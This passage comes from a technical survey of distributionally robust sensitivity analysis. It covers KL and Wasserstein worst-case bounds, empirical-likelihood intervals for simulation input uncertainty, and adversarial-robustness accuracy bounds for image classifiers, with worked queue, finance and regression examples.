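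A single draw that produced a "long wait" 51.9% of the time would have a coefficient of 0.71. The queue's coefficient is 2.4 times as large because the same error recurs in every service time. Treating the whole sequence of 100 service times as one case multiplies the divergence by 100, so the single-draw formula gives a coefficient of 7.1. This method always gives an upper limit on the coefficient, but it allows service times to depend on each other and to follow different distributions for different customers. The exact worst case over that larger ball is a 96% chance of a long wait, which is too high to be useful.

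Lam compared the one-server limits with six sequences of specific alternatives, including faster and slower exponential servers, gamma distributions and mixtures of exponentials. All six stayed within the first-order limits up to a radius of 0.005. Alternatives that kept the mean service time at 1 had much less effect than those that changed it. Similarly, a standard formula for a long-running queue implies that slowing an exponential server by 10% raises the probability of a long wait by about 10.4 percentage points to first order, compared with 11.9 for the worst case. So for this queue, an analyst with limited time should probably check the mean service time before the shape of the distribution.

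Estimating the coefficient takes a lot of computing. To estimate the variance of $g$, Lam draws 100 values of $x$, simulates $g(x)$ 50 times for each, and measures how much the 100 averages differ. Simulation noise inflates these differences, so the estimator subtracts the variance due to noise. Lam repeats the procedure 20 times to get a margin of error. Each simulated value of $g(x)$ takes 100 runs of the queue, one for each position in the sequence, so the total is ten million runs.

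### Dependence between successive draws

The analysis so far assumes that the draws are independent, but real arrivals often aren't. At a call centre, for example, a busy minute tends to follow another busy minute. In *Sensitivity to Serial Dependency of Input Processes*, Lam (2016) holds the distribution of each draw fixed and examines how badly dependence between successive draws could affect the output.

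The radius now limits Pearson's $\phi^2$ coefficient, which is the chi-square distance between the joint distribution of two successive draws and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$\phi^2=E_0\left[\left(\frac{dP(X,Y)}{dP_0(X,Y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

The measure $\phi^2$ is zero for independent draws. For two yes-or-no variables it is the square of their correlation, and for two normal variables a value of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction. For small shifts the KL divergence is about half as large as $\phi^2$, so these values are not on the same scale as the radii above. $\phi^2$ covers every form of dependence. An analyst could vary a correlation instead, but a correlation fully describes the dependence only within a particular family of models.

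As in the bank example with fixed marginals, dependence affects the average output only through the part that the two variables don't explain separately. For two draws, this part is

$$r(x,y)=h(x,y)-E_0[h\mid X=x]-E_0[h\mid Y=y]+\mu,$$

and for small radii the extreme values of the average are exactly $\mu\pm\mathrm{sd}(r)\sqrt\eta$. For the two photographs, $r(x,y)=(x-0.1)(y-0.1)$, with standard deviation 0.09. If poor lighting gives the two errors a correlation of 0.2, the escape rate rises from 1% to $1\%+0.09\times0.2=2.8\%$. That is a far bigger increase than the worst shift in the classifier's error rate produced above, even though the error rate is still 10%.

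For a long sequence, Lam considers processes in which each draw may depend on the one before it but, given that one, not on anything earlier. The joint distribution of two neighbouring draws then determines the whole process. Let $H(x,y)$ be the expected output given that two neighbours equal $x$ and $y$, summed over every position the pair could occupy, and let $R$ be the interaction part of $H$, defined in the same way as $r$. To first order, the average output ranges over

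$$\mu\pm\mathrm{sd}(R)\sqrt\eta.$$

A simulation estimates $\mathrm{sd}(R)$ with a standard two-way analysis of variance. It fills a table, with values of $x$ as rows and values of $y$ as columns, then removes the row effects, the column effects and the noise.

Lam's example is a one-server queue with an arrival rate of 0.8, a service rate of 1 and possibly dependent times between arrivals. The thirtieth customer has about a 48% chance of waiting longer than 2, and the coefficient is 0.17. A $\phi^2$ of 0.04 can therefore move this probability by about 3.4 percentage points in either direction. The mean wait, about 3, can move by 0.36. The coefficient rises from 0.13 for the tenth customer to 0.20 for the fiftieth because later customers have more arrivals ahead of them.

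The coefficient also depends on what counts as a long wait. It is 0.13 for waits above 1, peaks at 0.20 for waits above 4 and falls to 0.08 for waits above 10. Lam concludes that dependence matters most for probabilities in the middle of the range, which is true in percentage points. But the probability of a wait above 10 is below 11%, and relative to the probability, the coefficient is more than twice as large for waits above 10 as for waits above 2.

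Simulations of particular dependent models stayed within the limits for the mean wait. A process built from a normal autoregression came closest to those limits, and two processes driven by a hidden two-state switch had less effect. In another example, a trader hedges a one-year stock option at 100 dates, with an average hedging error of 4.81. A $\phi^2$ of 0.04 can change that average by about 0.42, and an autoregression came close to this worst case. Standard models therefore understate the risk by different amounts in different systems, and an analyst needs the worst-case figure to know by how much.

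Dependence that reaches back two steps requires a second radius to limit the part that one-step dependence doesn't explain. The two first-order effects add, although Lam proves only that their sum is an upper bound on the combined effect.

Dependence is worth treating separately from the shape of the distribution because it is harder to learn from data. With enough data, the empirical distribution of service times approaches the true one. But most dependence models that are easy to simulate are essentially linear, so the best-fitting one may remain wrong however much data there is. Lam suggests running a simple independent model and choosing the radius from historical data.

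### A confidence interval for a simulation's output

Suppose the analyst has 30 observed times between arrivals and 25 observed service times, and runs the simulation by drawing from those. The result will contain both simulation noise, which shrinks as the number of runs grows, and input uncertainty, which is the error from having so few observations and remains no matter how many runs the analyst does.

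Lam and Qian (2017), in *Optimization-based Quantification of Simulation Input Uncertainty via Empirical Likelihood*, use the many-draw sensitivity to construct an interval that covers both. There are $m$ inputs. Input $i$ has $n_i$ observations, and each run draws from it $T_i$ times. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Run the simulation $R_1$ times with equal weights on the observations. In each run, record the output and count how often each observation came up. The estimated influence of observation $j$ of input $i$ is the average over runs of
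$$(\text{output}-\text{mean output})\times(n_i\times\text{count}-T_i).$$
2. Find the weights $w_{ij}$ that make the weighted sum of the influences as large as possible, and those that make it as small as possible, subject to
$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log(n_iw_{ij})\le3.84,$$
with the weights for each input adding up to 1.
3. Run the simulation $R_2$ more times with each of the two sets of weights. The two average outputs are the ends of the interval.

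The first step estimates each observation's influence from the covariance, across runs, between how often the observation is drawn and the output. For example, a long service time gets a high influence if runs in which it comes up often also tend to have long waits. The same $R_1$ runs are used for every observation of every input, so this takes much less computation than fixing one draw at a time. But each observation comes up only occasionally, and the variance of the noise in its estimated influence is roughly $n_iT_i/R_1$ times the variance of the output. $R_1$ must therefore be large compared with the number of observations.

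The second step, unlike the original problem, is convex because it uses the influences to replace the output with a linear approximation. Lam and Qian prove that within this set of weights the approximation error is of order $1/n$, while the interval's width is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The solution has the same form as the empirical likelihood weights for a single average, with one multiplier shared by all the inputs and a separate constant for each input.

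The third step reruns the simulation with the new weights because the two end points from the linear approximation can be impossible values, such as negative waiting times. The rerun always produces waits that could occur, and it captures some of the curvature that the approximation leaves out.

### One limit for all the inputs

The constant is 3.84 whether there are two inputs or fourteen. This looks too generous to the analyst, since more unknown distributions should mean more uncertainty. They do, but the extra uncertainty enters through the influences. The interval is still for one number, and to first order the error in that number is a sum of independent averages, one for each input. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the influence of input $i$, Lam and Qian show that the likelihood statistic at the true value is approximately

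$$\left(\frac{\sum_i(\text{error from input }i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2/n_i}}\right)^2,$$

the square of a single standard normal variable. Owen's theorem is the case of one input.

The interval has the right width only if the inputs share one limit. Suppose the arrival data contribute a standard error of 0.3 minutes to the mean wait and the service data contribute 0.4. Their combined standard error is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$ minutes, so a 95% interval should extend 0.98 minutes on either side. Under a shared limit of 3.84, the most harmful weights use 1.38 on arrivals and 2.46 on service times, which moves the mean wait by 0.98 minutes to first order. If each input had its own limit of 3.84, both could be moved to their extremes at once, and the interval would extend 1.37 minutes on either side. With fourteen equally important inputs, separate limits would make the interval 3.7 times as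 wide as it should be.

The shared limit applies to the average KL divergence over the inputs, with each input weighted by its number of observations. The radius is $3.84/(2N)$, where $N$ is the total number of observations. Lam and Qian point out that nobody who wanted a set containing the true distributions, the usual aim of robust optimization, would have chosen this average.

### Three ways to handle simulation noise

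The end points from step 3 are averages over $R_2$ runs, so they are also noisy. Lam and Qian offer three versions of the algorithm that differ only in how they handle this noise.

The basic version ignores the noise and has the right coverage in large samples only if $R_2$ is large compared with the number of observations. The evaluation-adjusted version adds 1.96 standard errors of simulation noise at each end. This makes the interval too wide, because independent errors partly cancel, and the coverage of a nominal 95% interval can reach about 99.4%. The fully adjusted version widens the interval only as much as the combined error requires. Its large-sample coverage is between 95% and 95.06%, even if $R_2$ is much smaller than the number of observations.

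Suppose simulation noise in this example has a standard error of 0.3 minutes, compared with 0.5 from the inputs. The basic interval still extends about 0.98 minutes on either side. The evaluation-adjusted interval extends $1.96\times(0.5+0.3)=1.57$ minutes, and the fully adjusted interval extends $1.96\times\sqrt{0.5^2+0.3^2}=1.14$ minutes.

### Comparison with the bootstrap and the delta method

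Lam and Qian compared their intervals with two alternatives. The bootstrap resamples the observations many times, runs the simulation several times on each resample, averages the outputs for each resample, and takes the middle 95% of those averages. The delta method uses the same estimated influences as step 1, but only to calculate a standard error for an ordinary symmetric interval.

The table shows coverage and average width for nominal 95% intervals. The first two columns are for the mean wait of the tenth customer in a one-server queue. The third is for the probability that a project with 14 tasks overruns a deadline. The true probability is 7.5%. Each method used a total of 2,000 runs in the first column, 8,000 in the second and 60,000 in the third.

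| Method | Queue, 30 and 25 observations | Queue, 120 and 100 observations | Project, 400 to 480 observations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $R_2=50$ | 89.2%, 4.79 | 89.6%, 2.45 | 43.0%, 0.032 |
| Evaluation-adjusted, $R_2=50$ | 96.0%, 6.16 | 98.8%, 3.94 | 94.9%, 0.172 |
| Fully adjusted, $R_2=50$ | 91.5%, 5.06 | 94.3%, 2.90 | 93.2%, 0.141 |
| Fully adjusted, $R_2=500$ | 90.5%, 4.72 | 94.3%, 2.45 | 93.4%, 0.055 |
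| Bootstrap, 50 resamples | 91.2%, 4.90 | 92.7%, 2.56 | 97.6%, 0.047 |
| Bootstrap, 1,000 resamples | 99.2%, 7.74 | 100%, 4.19 | 100%, 0.134 |
| Delta method | 84.9%, 4.66 | 92.0%, 2.45 | 94.3%, 0.035 |

Each queue figure comes from 1,000 simulated data sets, so differences of a point or two mean little. The basic version is clearly unsafe when $R_2$ is small, and for the project it misses the true probability more than half the time.

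The bootstrap can do well if the analyst divides the runs suitably. With 1,000 resamples and only a few runs on each, simulation noise spreads the averages out and makes the intervals much too wide. An adaptive bootstrap, which concentrates runs on the resamples near the interval's ends, did about as well as the fully adjusted version. This comparison somewhat favors the adaptive bootstrap, because Lam and Qian tried ten random settings for its tuning parameters and reported the best few. In the smaller queue experiment, the worst of the ten settings had 80% coverage.

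The fully adjusted version is the easiest to use because its coverage barely changes with $R_2$, though its width does change. For the project, an interval 0.141 wide is nearly twice the probability it estimates. Lam and Qian recommend several hundred runs for small probabilities.

The comparison with the delta method gave mixed results. The delta method did badly in the small queue experiment, where 54% of its intervals extended below zero. Cutting them off at zero would not have raised the coverage, since the true wait is never negative. Even with 50,000 runs per interval, it covered the true value only 86.6% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the likelihood method. For the project, it had the right coverage and an interval about a third narrower than the fully adjusted one. It also did as well on the average completion time of a five-task project, which Lam and Qian attribute to the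 completion time being nearly linear in the task times. The evidence favours the fully adjusted interval when observations are few and the output is close to a natural boundary, but in other cases the delta method is simpler and sometimes better.

The 91.8% coverage is below 95%, so removing the simulation noise doesn't remove empirical likelihood's undercoverage in small samples. With about four times as many observations, the corresponding coverage was 93.7%.

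Which method is fastest depends on whether the simulation runs or the other calculations take longer. The bootstrap needs enough runs on every resample to outweigh the noise, so it needs a multiple of the runs that the likelihood method does. But the likelihood method has to estimate an influence for every observation. In the project example, it took 1.4 seconds per interval, compared with 1.3 for the delta method and 0.08 for the bootstrap. The simulations in that example were very fast. If each run took a second, the extra second of calculation would be negligible, and the number of runs would determine which method was fastest.

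### Larger sets of input distributions

Lam and Qian's algorithm needs to linearise the problem only once because its set of weights is small and shrinks as data accumulate. *Robust Analysis in Stochastic Simulation* (Ghosh and Lam, 2015) considers sets that may be large, for use when data are scarce or the analyst wants to allow for more than sampling error.

One of their examples is expert opinion. Suppose an expert can say only that a task takes between 1 and 9 days, and 4 on average. Analysts commonly assume a triangular distribution with that range and mean. For a project of two such tasks done in parallel, with independent durations, this gives an average completion time of 5.0 days. But given what the expert said, the average could be as low as 4 days, if each task always takes 4, or as high as 5.9, if each takes either 1 day or 9.

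Ghosh and Lam search for the extremes over all input distributions that satisfy the stated constraints, which can be limits on averages or a divergence ball for each input:

1. Draw a random set of possible values for each input and consider only distributions on those values.
2. Simulate the system under the current weights and estimate the influence of each value.
3. Find the permitted weights that are best according to these influences alone, which is a convex problem.
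4. Move part of the way towards them by mixing the old weights with the new, and return to step 2.

Mixing keeps the weights within the permitted set, because the set is convex. This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe method, with simulated influences instead of exact derivatives. The number of runs per round has to grow, or noise in the influences would keep pushing step 3 towards the wrong weights. The interval above in effect takes a single full step of this method, starting from equal weights.

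If the original sets contain the true input distributions, the true performance lies between the minimum and the maximum. Divergence balls must have the larger radius discussed earlier to contain these distributions, and that radius is usually larger than necessary for a single performance measure.

Restricting the inputs to $n$ random values adds an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. The restricted range is always inside the full one, so the interval is too narrow, and adding values widens it. The values must also come from a distribution with tails at least as heavy as those of the true distribution, or the search may miss the most damaging cases. Ghosh and Lam advise against the method for inputs with many dependent components, where the error could be much larger.

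These guarantees apply to the true minimum and maximum over the restricted sets, which the search may not find. Like the search for the lowest disagreement rate at the start of this section, it can stop at a point that is only locally best, and a maximum that is too low is not a safe upper limit. Starting the search from several sets of weights reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Ghosh and Lam derive convergence rates for non-convex problems in terms of the step sizes and the number of runs. These rates are generally slower than those in two other analyses from the same period, which assume a smoothness condition that the simulated influences violate. Ghosh and Lam's numerical experiments test the random choice of values and the convergence of the search separately.

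All of these methods start from data or opinions about the inputs. Sometimes only the outputs are recorded, as when a hospital logs how long patients wait but not how long each consultation takes. *Optimization-based Calibration of Simulation Input Models* (Goeva et al., 2019) computes bounds on input quantities over all input distributions whose simulated outputs are statistically compatible with the observed ones. The outputs may not determine the input distribution uniquely. If the classifier's results on the two photographs disagree for 18% of parts, its error rate could be 10% or 90%, and more data on disagreement would not show which is correct.

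## Shifts that move data points

Suppose a factory replaces its camera, and every photograph comes out slightly brighter. As with the night-time photographs earlier, reweighting the test set can't produce pictures it lacks, so the KL divergence is infinite whether the brightness changes by a tenth or a thousandth. If an analyst knows only that the new pictures are up to 5% brighter, looking only at the losses doesn't help, because the 5% limit doesn't determine a KL radius.

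### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose two equally likely photographs have brightness 0.2 and 0.6, and the new camera gives 0.3 and 0.9 instead. Moving 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.9 gives an average distance of 0.2. Moving 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.3 produces the same new distribution, but the average distance is 0.5. The Wasserstein distance is the smaller of the two, 0.2.

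In general, a plan is a joint distribution $\pi$ of an old case $X$ and a new case $Y$, where $X$ has distribution $P$ and $Y$ has distribution $Q$. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is

$$W_p(P,Q)=\min_\pi\Big(E_\pi\|X-Y\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For the two photographs, the distance is 0.2 at order 1 and 0.224 at order 2, which uses the root-mean-square move. As the order $p$ goes to infinity, the distance approaches 0.3, the largest single move.

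The analyst also has to choose the distance between cases. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) makes the distance between images with different labels infinite, so the adversary can alter a picture of a cat but can't turn it into a picture of a dog. With inputs like age and blood pressure, the analyst has to decide how many years equal one unit of pressure, and this choice affects every result below. An advantage is that the radius is in the units of the inputs, so for images it can be set from knowledge about the camera. We write $\rho$ for this radius to distinguish it from the divergence radius $\eta$.

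### The worst case depends on the gradient of the loss

Start with order 2 and let each case $x$ move by a small displacement $d(x)$. The new distribution stays in the ball if $E_{P_0}\|d\|^2\le\rho^2$. The loss of case $x$ changes by about $\nabla h(x)\cdot d(x)$, where $\nabla h$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$E_{P_0}[\nabla h\cdot d]\le\sqrt{E_{P_0}\|\nabla h\|^2}\,\sqrt{E_{P_0}\|d\|^2}\le\rho\,\Gamma,\qquad \Gamma=\sqrt{E_{P_0}\|\nabla h\|^2}.$$

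The two sides are equal when $d$ is proportional to the gradient and uses the whole budget. Every case then moves in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and it moves further where the loss is steeper. The worst case is therefore

$$\max_{W_2(Q,P_0)\le\rho}E_Q[h]=\mu+\rho\,\Gamma+o(\rho).$$

*Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) proves this without assuming that each case moves as a whole. An adversary may split a case's probability and send the parts to different places, but gains nothing by doing so, to first order in the radius. For order 2, the theorem requires a continuous gradient that grows no faster than linearly and a $P_0$ with finite variance.

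A forecasting model with squared-error loss provides a check on the formula, because the exact worst case is known. If the model's errors have root mean square $s$, the gradient of the loss with respect to each error is twice that error, so $\Gamma=2s$ and the formula gives $s^2+2s\rho$. The exact worst case is $(s+\rho)^2$, which the adversary reaches by scaling every error by the same factor. With $s=1$ and $\rho=0.05$, the formula gives a mean squared error of 1.10, and the exact value is 1.1025.

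The rise is proportional to the radius $\rho$ for Wasserstein distance and to the square root of the radius for KL divergence. They differ only because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. If the Wasserstein radius were also expressed as a squared distance, $\rho^2$, the rise would be proportional to its square root too.

The main difference is that Lam's coefficient depends on how much the loss varies between cases, while this one depends on how steeply the loss changes as a case moves. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. If every test case is identical, $\sigma$ is zero, but the loss may still rise sharply when the cases move. Conversely, if the loss is 0 in one cluster of cases and 1 in another cluster far away, $\sigma$ may be large, but $\Gamma$ is zero.

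Heavy tails also matter less here than under KL. For the repair bills discussed earlier, the KL worst case was infinite at every radius. With the bill itself as the loss, the gradient is 1 everywhere, and the worst-case mean in an order-2 Wasserstein ball is exactly $1.5+\rho$. Raising a share $\epsilon$ of the bills by an amount $t$ uses a distance of $\sqrt\epsilon\,t$ but adds only $\epsilon t$ to the mean, so for the same distance, raising a few bills by a lot increases the mean less than raising every bill by a little.

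Extra constraints on the shift reduce the coefficient, as they did for reweighting. Bartl and colleagues give the example of a call option, which pays the amount by which a share price exceeds a fixed strike price. The payoff has slope 1 above the strike and 0 below. Pricing theory fixes the mean of the future price, so the adversary gains nothing by raising every price equally, and the coefficient becomes the standard deviation of the slope instead of its root mean square. Suppose today's price is 1, the strike is 1.2, the option runs for a year and volatility is 20%. The share then has a 15.6% chance of finishing above the strike, and the coefficient is 0.36. The traditional test, which changes only the volatility, gives about 0.28 on the same scale.

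### The exponent and the choice of norm

For any order $p$ above 1, Bartl and colleagues' coefficient is

$$\Big(E_{P_0}\|\nabla h\|^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

A higher order makes uneven moves more expensive, so the steepest cases have less influence on the answer. Suppose the gradient has size 1 for half of the photographs and 3 for the other half:

| Order $p$ | What the radius limits | Coefficient | Value here |
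|---|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | average move | close to the largest gradient | 3 |
| 2 | root-mean-square move | root-mean-square gradient | 2.24 |
| infinity | largest move | average gradient | 2 |

At order 2, the photographs in the steep half move three times as far as those in the other half. At order infinity, every photograph moves by the full $\rho$.

When the order $p$ is 1, a distant region of high loss can affect the slope. Moving a share $\epsilon$ of the cases by a fixed distance $t$ is a shift of size $\epsilon^{1/p}t$, so a shift of size $\rho$ can move a share proportional to $\rho^p$. For $p$ above 1, that share is negligible compared with $\rho$ when $\rho$ is small, so only the local gradient matters. At order 1, the share is proportional to $\rho$ itself, which is large enough to change the slope.

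The size of the gradient also depends on how the analyst measures a move. If the radius limits the largest change to any one pixel, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. The worst move then changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. With order infinity, this is the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers. Bai and colleagues recover it as a special case of their own attack.

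### Second-order terms

Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, adds the next term. For a loss with a single input and order 2, the expansion becomes

$$\mu+\rho\,\Gamma+\frac{\rho^2}{2\Gamma^2}\,E_{P_0}\big[h''(X)\,h'(X)^2\big]+o(\rho^2).$$

The new term is the average curvature of the loss along the first-order worst move. The worst move changes slightly as the radius grows, but this affects the total only at third order. For squared error the term equals $\rho^2$, exactly the amount the first-order formula left out. Sauldubois also covers performance measures that aren't plain averages. These need a further term for the interaction between two moved draws, similar to the term $\nu$ in Lam's expansion for simulated systems.

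The theorem's conditions are restrictive. $P_0$ must have no point masses, which rules out empirical distributions. For an average loss, Sauldubois shows that the remaining conditions hold if the loss is strongly concave and its gradient stays away from zero. The formula still works for squared error, which meets neither requirement, so the conditions are probably stronger than necessary. In a numerical example, the linear approximation is clearly wrong beyond a radius of 0.25, while the second-order one remains close. That radius is in the example's units and doesn't carry over to other problems.

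### Re-optimising the model

A developer who expects the shift could replace the original model with the one that has the lowest worst-case loss. Bartl and colleagues prove that this brings no first-order gain, because the lowest achievable worst-case loss rises at the same rate as the worst-case loss of the model that was best before the shift.

Linear regression shows why. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, prove that if only the inputs can move, the worst-case mean squared error of a regression with coefficients $\beta$ is

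$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}+\rho\,\|\beta\|\Big)^2.$$

Minimising this over $\beta$ is a form of regularised regression, in which the radius sets the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. If the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single feature, the method is the square-root LASSO, which statisticians already used for other reasons.

Suppose $y$ equals $x$ plus noise, where $x$ and the noise both have mean zero and variance 1. The best coefficient is 1, with a mean squared error of 1. At $\rho=0.1$, the worst-case error of this model is $1.1^2=1.21$. Re-optimising lowers the coefficient to about 0.90 and the worst-case error to 1.199. The new model therefore avoids only 0.011 of the 0.21 increase, which is about $\rho^2$. The improvement is small because the loss is flat near its minimum, which is also why the interval for the best achievable loss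 has the same radius as the interval for a single model.

The theorem has an exception when several models are equally good under $P_0$. The developer should then choose the one with the smallest gradient, which does help to first order. Large neural networks may be close to this case, since many networks can fit the same data about equally well but differ greatly in how steep their losses are. That would help explain why training against altered images can affect them so much.

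### From loss to accuracy in neural networks

The gradient formula fails for accuracy. A photograph's error is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change to the photograph almost never alters it, so the gradient is zero for nearly every photograph, even though accuracy can be very sensitive to small shifts. Suppose 1% of all photographs are correctly classified and lie within a distance of 0.01 of the boundary with another class, a further 1% lie within the next 0.01, and so on. An adversary who can move each photograph by at most 0.01 can cause 1% of them to be misclassified. An adversary who must keep the root-mean-square move $\rho$ to 0.01 can move only the nearest 6.7%, pushing them across the boundary. In the second case, the drop in accuracy is proportional to $\rho^{2/3}$, so its slope at $\rho = 0$ is infinite.

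Bai and colleagues get round this by working with the smooth loss used in training, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Let $A$ be the accuracy, $c$ the average loss on correctly classified photographs and $w$ the average loss on misclassified ones. The overall average is $Ac+(1-A)w$. If accuracy falls to $A_\rho$ and neither group's average loss falls, the overall average must rise by at least $(w-c)(A-A_\rho)$. To first order it can rise by at most $\rho\,\Gamma$, so

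$$A-A_\rho\lesssim\frac{\rho\,\Gamma}{w-c}.$$

For example, with $c=0.1$, $w=2.1$, $\Gamma=5$ and $\rho=0.01$, accuracy can fall by about 2.5 percentage points.

The weak step is the assumption about the group averages. A photograph that has only just crossed the boundary has a loss of about $\log2\approx0.69$ if the model is choosing between two classes, far below 2.1. An adversary can therefore cause more errors for a given rise in loss than the formula allows. Bai and colleagues exclude this by assuming that, at small radii, the correctly classified photographs and the misclassified ones each move as a group by much less than $\rho$. They interpret this as meaning that the classes are well separated. Taken literally, the condition fails whenever the adversary can use its budget on photographs that remain correctly classified. It also excludes photographs spread evenly up to the boundary,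 for which no linear bound can hold. The formula is therefore better treated as an approximation that has to be tested experimentally.

Their experiments, from 2023, used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. The table gives the average accuracy left after each attack, for limits of 8/255 on the change to any pixel and 0.5 on the Euclidean distance:

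| Attack | Pixel limit | Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|
| Same limit for every image (AutoAttack) | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| Root-mean-square limit, cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| Root-mean-square limit, standard attack loss | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Root-mean-square limit, corrected attack loss | 45.5% | 61.7% |

In theory, an adversary can do at least as much damage under a root-mean-square limit as under the same limit on every image. The second and third rows mostly don't show this because those attacks use up part of the limit on images that the network already gets wrong. The corrected loss is zero for such images, so an attack that uses it doesn't move them. One network's accuracy was 95.5% on unaltered images, 91.8% when each image could move by up to 0.25, and 83.5% when 0.25 was the root-mean-square limit. A network that resists the usual attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to an adversary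 who can concentrate on the images that are easiest to attack.

Computing the accuracy bounds for 100 images took at most 1.5 seconds, while AutoAttack took between 3 and 40 minutes depending on the network. Bai and colleagues found the bounds reliable for small budgets. At 8/255, where the loss no longer rose linearly with the budget, the lower bound for some networks was wrong because it was higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack. Replacing $\rho\,\Gamma$ with the rise in loss that a longer attack finds gives a better estimate but takes more computing time, and the estimate will still be too optimistic if the attack misses the worst case.

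### A confidence interval from transport

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy turn Wasserstein distance into a method of inference by imitating empirical likelihood. Instead of asking how much likelihood a reweighting loses, they ask how far the data must move before a hypothesised value becomes true. For an average loss of $m$, the least squared distance is

$$R(m)=\min\Big\{W_2(Q,\hat P_n)^2:\;E_Q[h]=m\Big\}.$$

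In the simplest example, the loss is the observation itself. The smallest shift that changes the mean to $m$ moves every observation by the same amount, so $R(m)=(\hat\mu-m)^2$. By the central limit theorem, $nR(\mu)$ converges to $\sigma^2$ times a $\chi^2_1$ variable.

For a general smooth loss, moving the data by $\rho$ in the worst direction changes the average by about $\rho\,\Gamma$. A change of $|\hat\mu-m|$ therefore requires a distance of about $|\hat\mu-m|/\Gamma$. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy's limit theorem makes this precise:

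$$nR(\mu)\to\frac{\sigma^2}{\Gamma^2}\,\chi^2_1\quad\text{in distribution.}$$

With the usual cut-off of 3.84, the radius for a 95% interval is

$$\rho=\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\sqrt n\;\Gamma}.$$

The interval runs from the lowest to the highest average loss in the ball of this radius around $\hat P_n$. To first order it extends $\rho\,\Gamma$ on either side of $\hat\mu$, and $\Gamma$ cancels:

$$\rho\,\Gamma=1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

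This is again the half-width of the ordinary interval. Calibration gives the same half-width for any distance whose worst case has a first-order formula, because calibrating means choosing the radius so that the interval contains the true average 95% of the time. If one model's loss is ten times as steep as another's but has the same standard deviation, its ball has a tenth of the radius and its interval has the same width. A calibrated interval therefore can't show which model's performance would drop less with a new camera.

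Calibrated intervals do differ at the next order. Suppose 100 forecasts have a mean squared error of 1, and the errors look normal with mean zero, so that the squared errors have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. Then $\Gamma=2$ and $\rho=0.139$, and the Wasserstein interval runs from $(1-0.139)^2$ to $(1+0.139)^2$:

| Method | 95% interval for the mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 to 1.28 |
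| Wasserstein, order 2 | 0.74 to 1.30 |
| Empirical likelihood, to second order | 0.77 to 1.33 |
| Exact, if the errors are known to be normal with mean zero | 0.77 to 1.35 |

Both alternatives shift the interval in the right direction, and empirical likelihood shifts it further. This single example, with one loss, gives no reason to prefer transport for an ordinary confidence interval.

Empirical likelihood is also more practical. Its cut-off is 3.84 whatever the data, while the Wasserstein radius requires estimates of $\sigma$ and $\Gamma$. The radius formula also fails for an error rate, because $\Gamma$ is zero. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy suggest that letting the data move beyond the observed points might improve coverage where empirical likelihood's coverage is too low, but they didn't set out to test this.

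*Sample Out-Of-Sample Inference Based on Wasserstein Distance* (Blanchet and Kang, 2016) uses transport to account for outcomes absent from the data, which reweighting can't do. An insurer has a sample of past outcomes, and a regulator supplies a list of stress scenarios that may never have occurred. The method lets probability move from the observed outcomes to any other observed outcome or stress scenario, with a penalty equal to the squared distance. A linear program finds the smallest total penalty at which the expected loss equals a given value. The resulting interval includes every expected loss that is plausible given the data if the scenarios can occur.

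With one risk factor, the least cost shrinks like $1/n$, as before. With three or more, it shrinks more slowly because probability can only jump to points on the lists, which are further apart in higher dimensions. The rate is $n^{-7/8}$ in three dimensions and approaches $n^{-1/2}$ as the number of dimensions grows. Using the radius for freely moving data would give an interval that is too narrow.

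### Regions for a model's parameters

Most of Blanchet, Kang and Murthy's paper is about confidence regions for a model's optimal parameters rather than its average loss. The hypothesis is that given parameter values are optimal, which for a convex loss means that the average gradient with respect to the parameters is zero. The confidence region consists of the parameter values that become optimal after a small enough movement of the data.

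A region of this kind doesn't give the model's performance. In the earlier example of predicting $y$ by a single number from 100 cases, the region for the best number is the sample mean plus or minus 0.20, while the interval for the best achievable loss extends 0.28 on either side. The region and the interval cover different quantities and need different radii.

The paper uses the region mainly to choose the penalty in regularised regression. The developer sets $\rho$ just large enough for the region to contain the true coefficients with the desired probability, then uses $\rho$ as the strength of the penalty. In the paper's experiments, this choice performed about as well as cross-validation, which has to refit the model for many candidate penalties. The paper also proves that, with high probability, the resulting worst-case loss is within $C/\sqrt n$ of the best achievable loss. But $C$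 depends on unknown features of $P_0$, so the result gives a rate of convergence, not an interval an analyst could report.

Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019) study confidence regions around the robust estimate. In Bartl and colleagues' restatement of the theorem, a radius of $1/\sqrt n$ leaves the estimate approximately normal with the same spread as the ordinary one, but moves its centre towards parameters with a smaller loss gradient. In the regression example with 100 cases, both estimates of the coefficient have standard error 0.1, but the ordinary estimate has mean 1 and the robust estimate has mean 0.9. An interval extending 1.96 standard errors either side of the robust estimate would cover the true coefficient only 83% of the time, so a valid region has to correct for the shift in the mean.

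### A ball large enough to contain the true distribution

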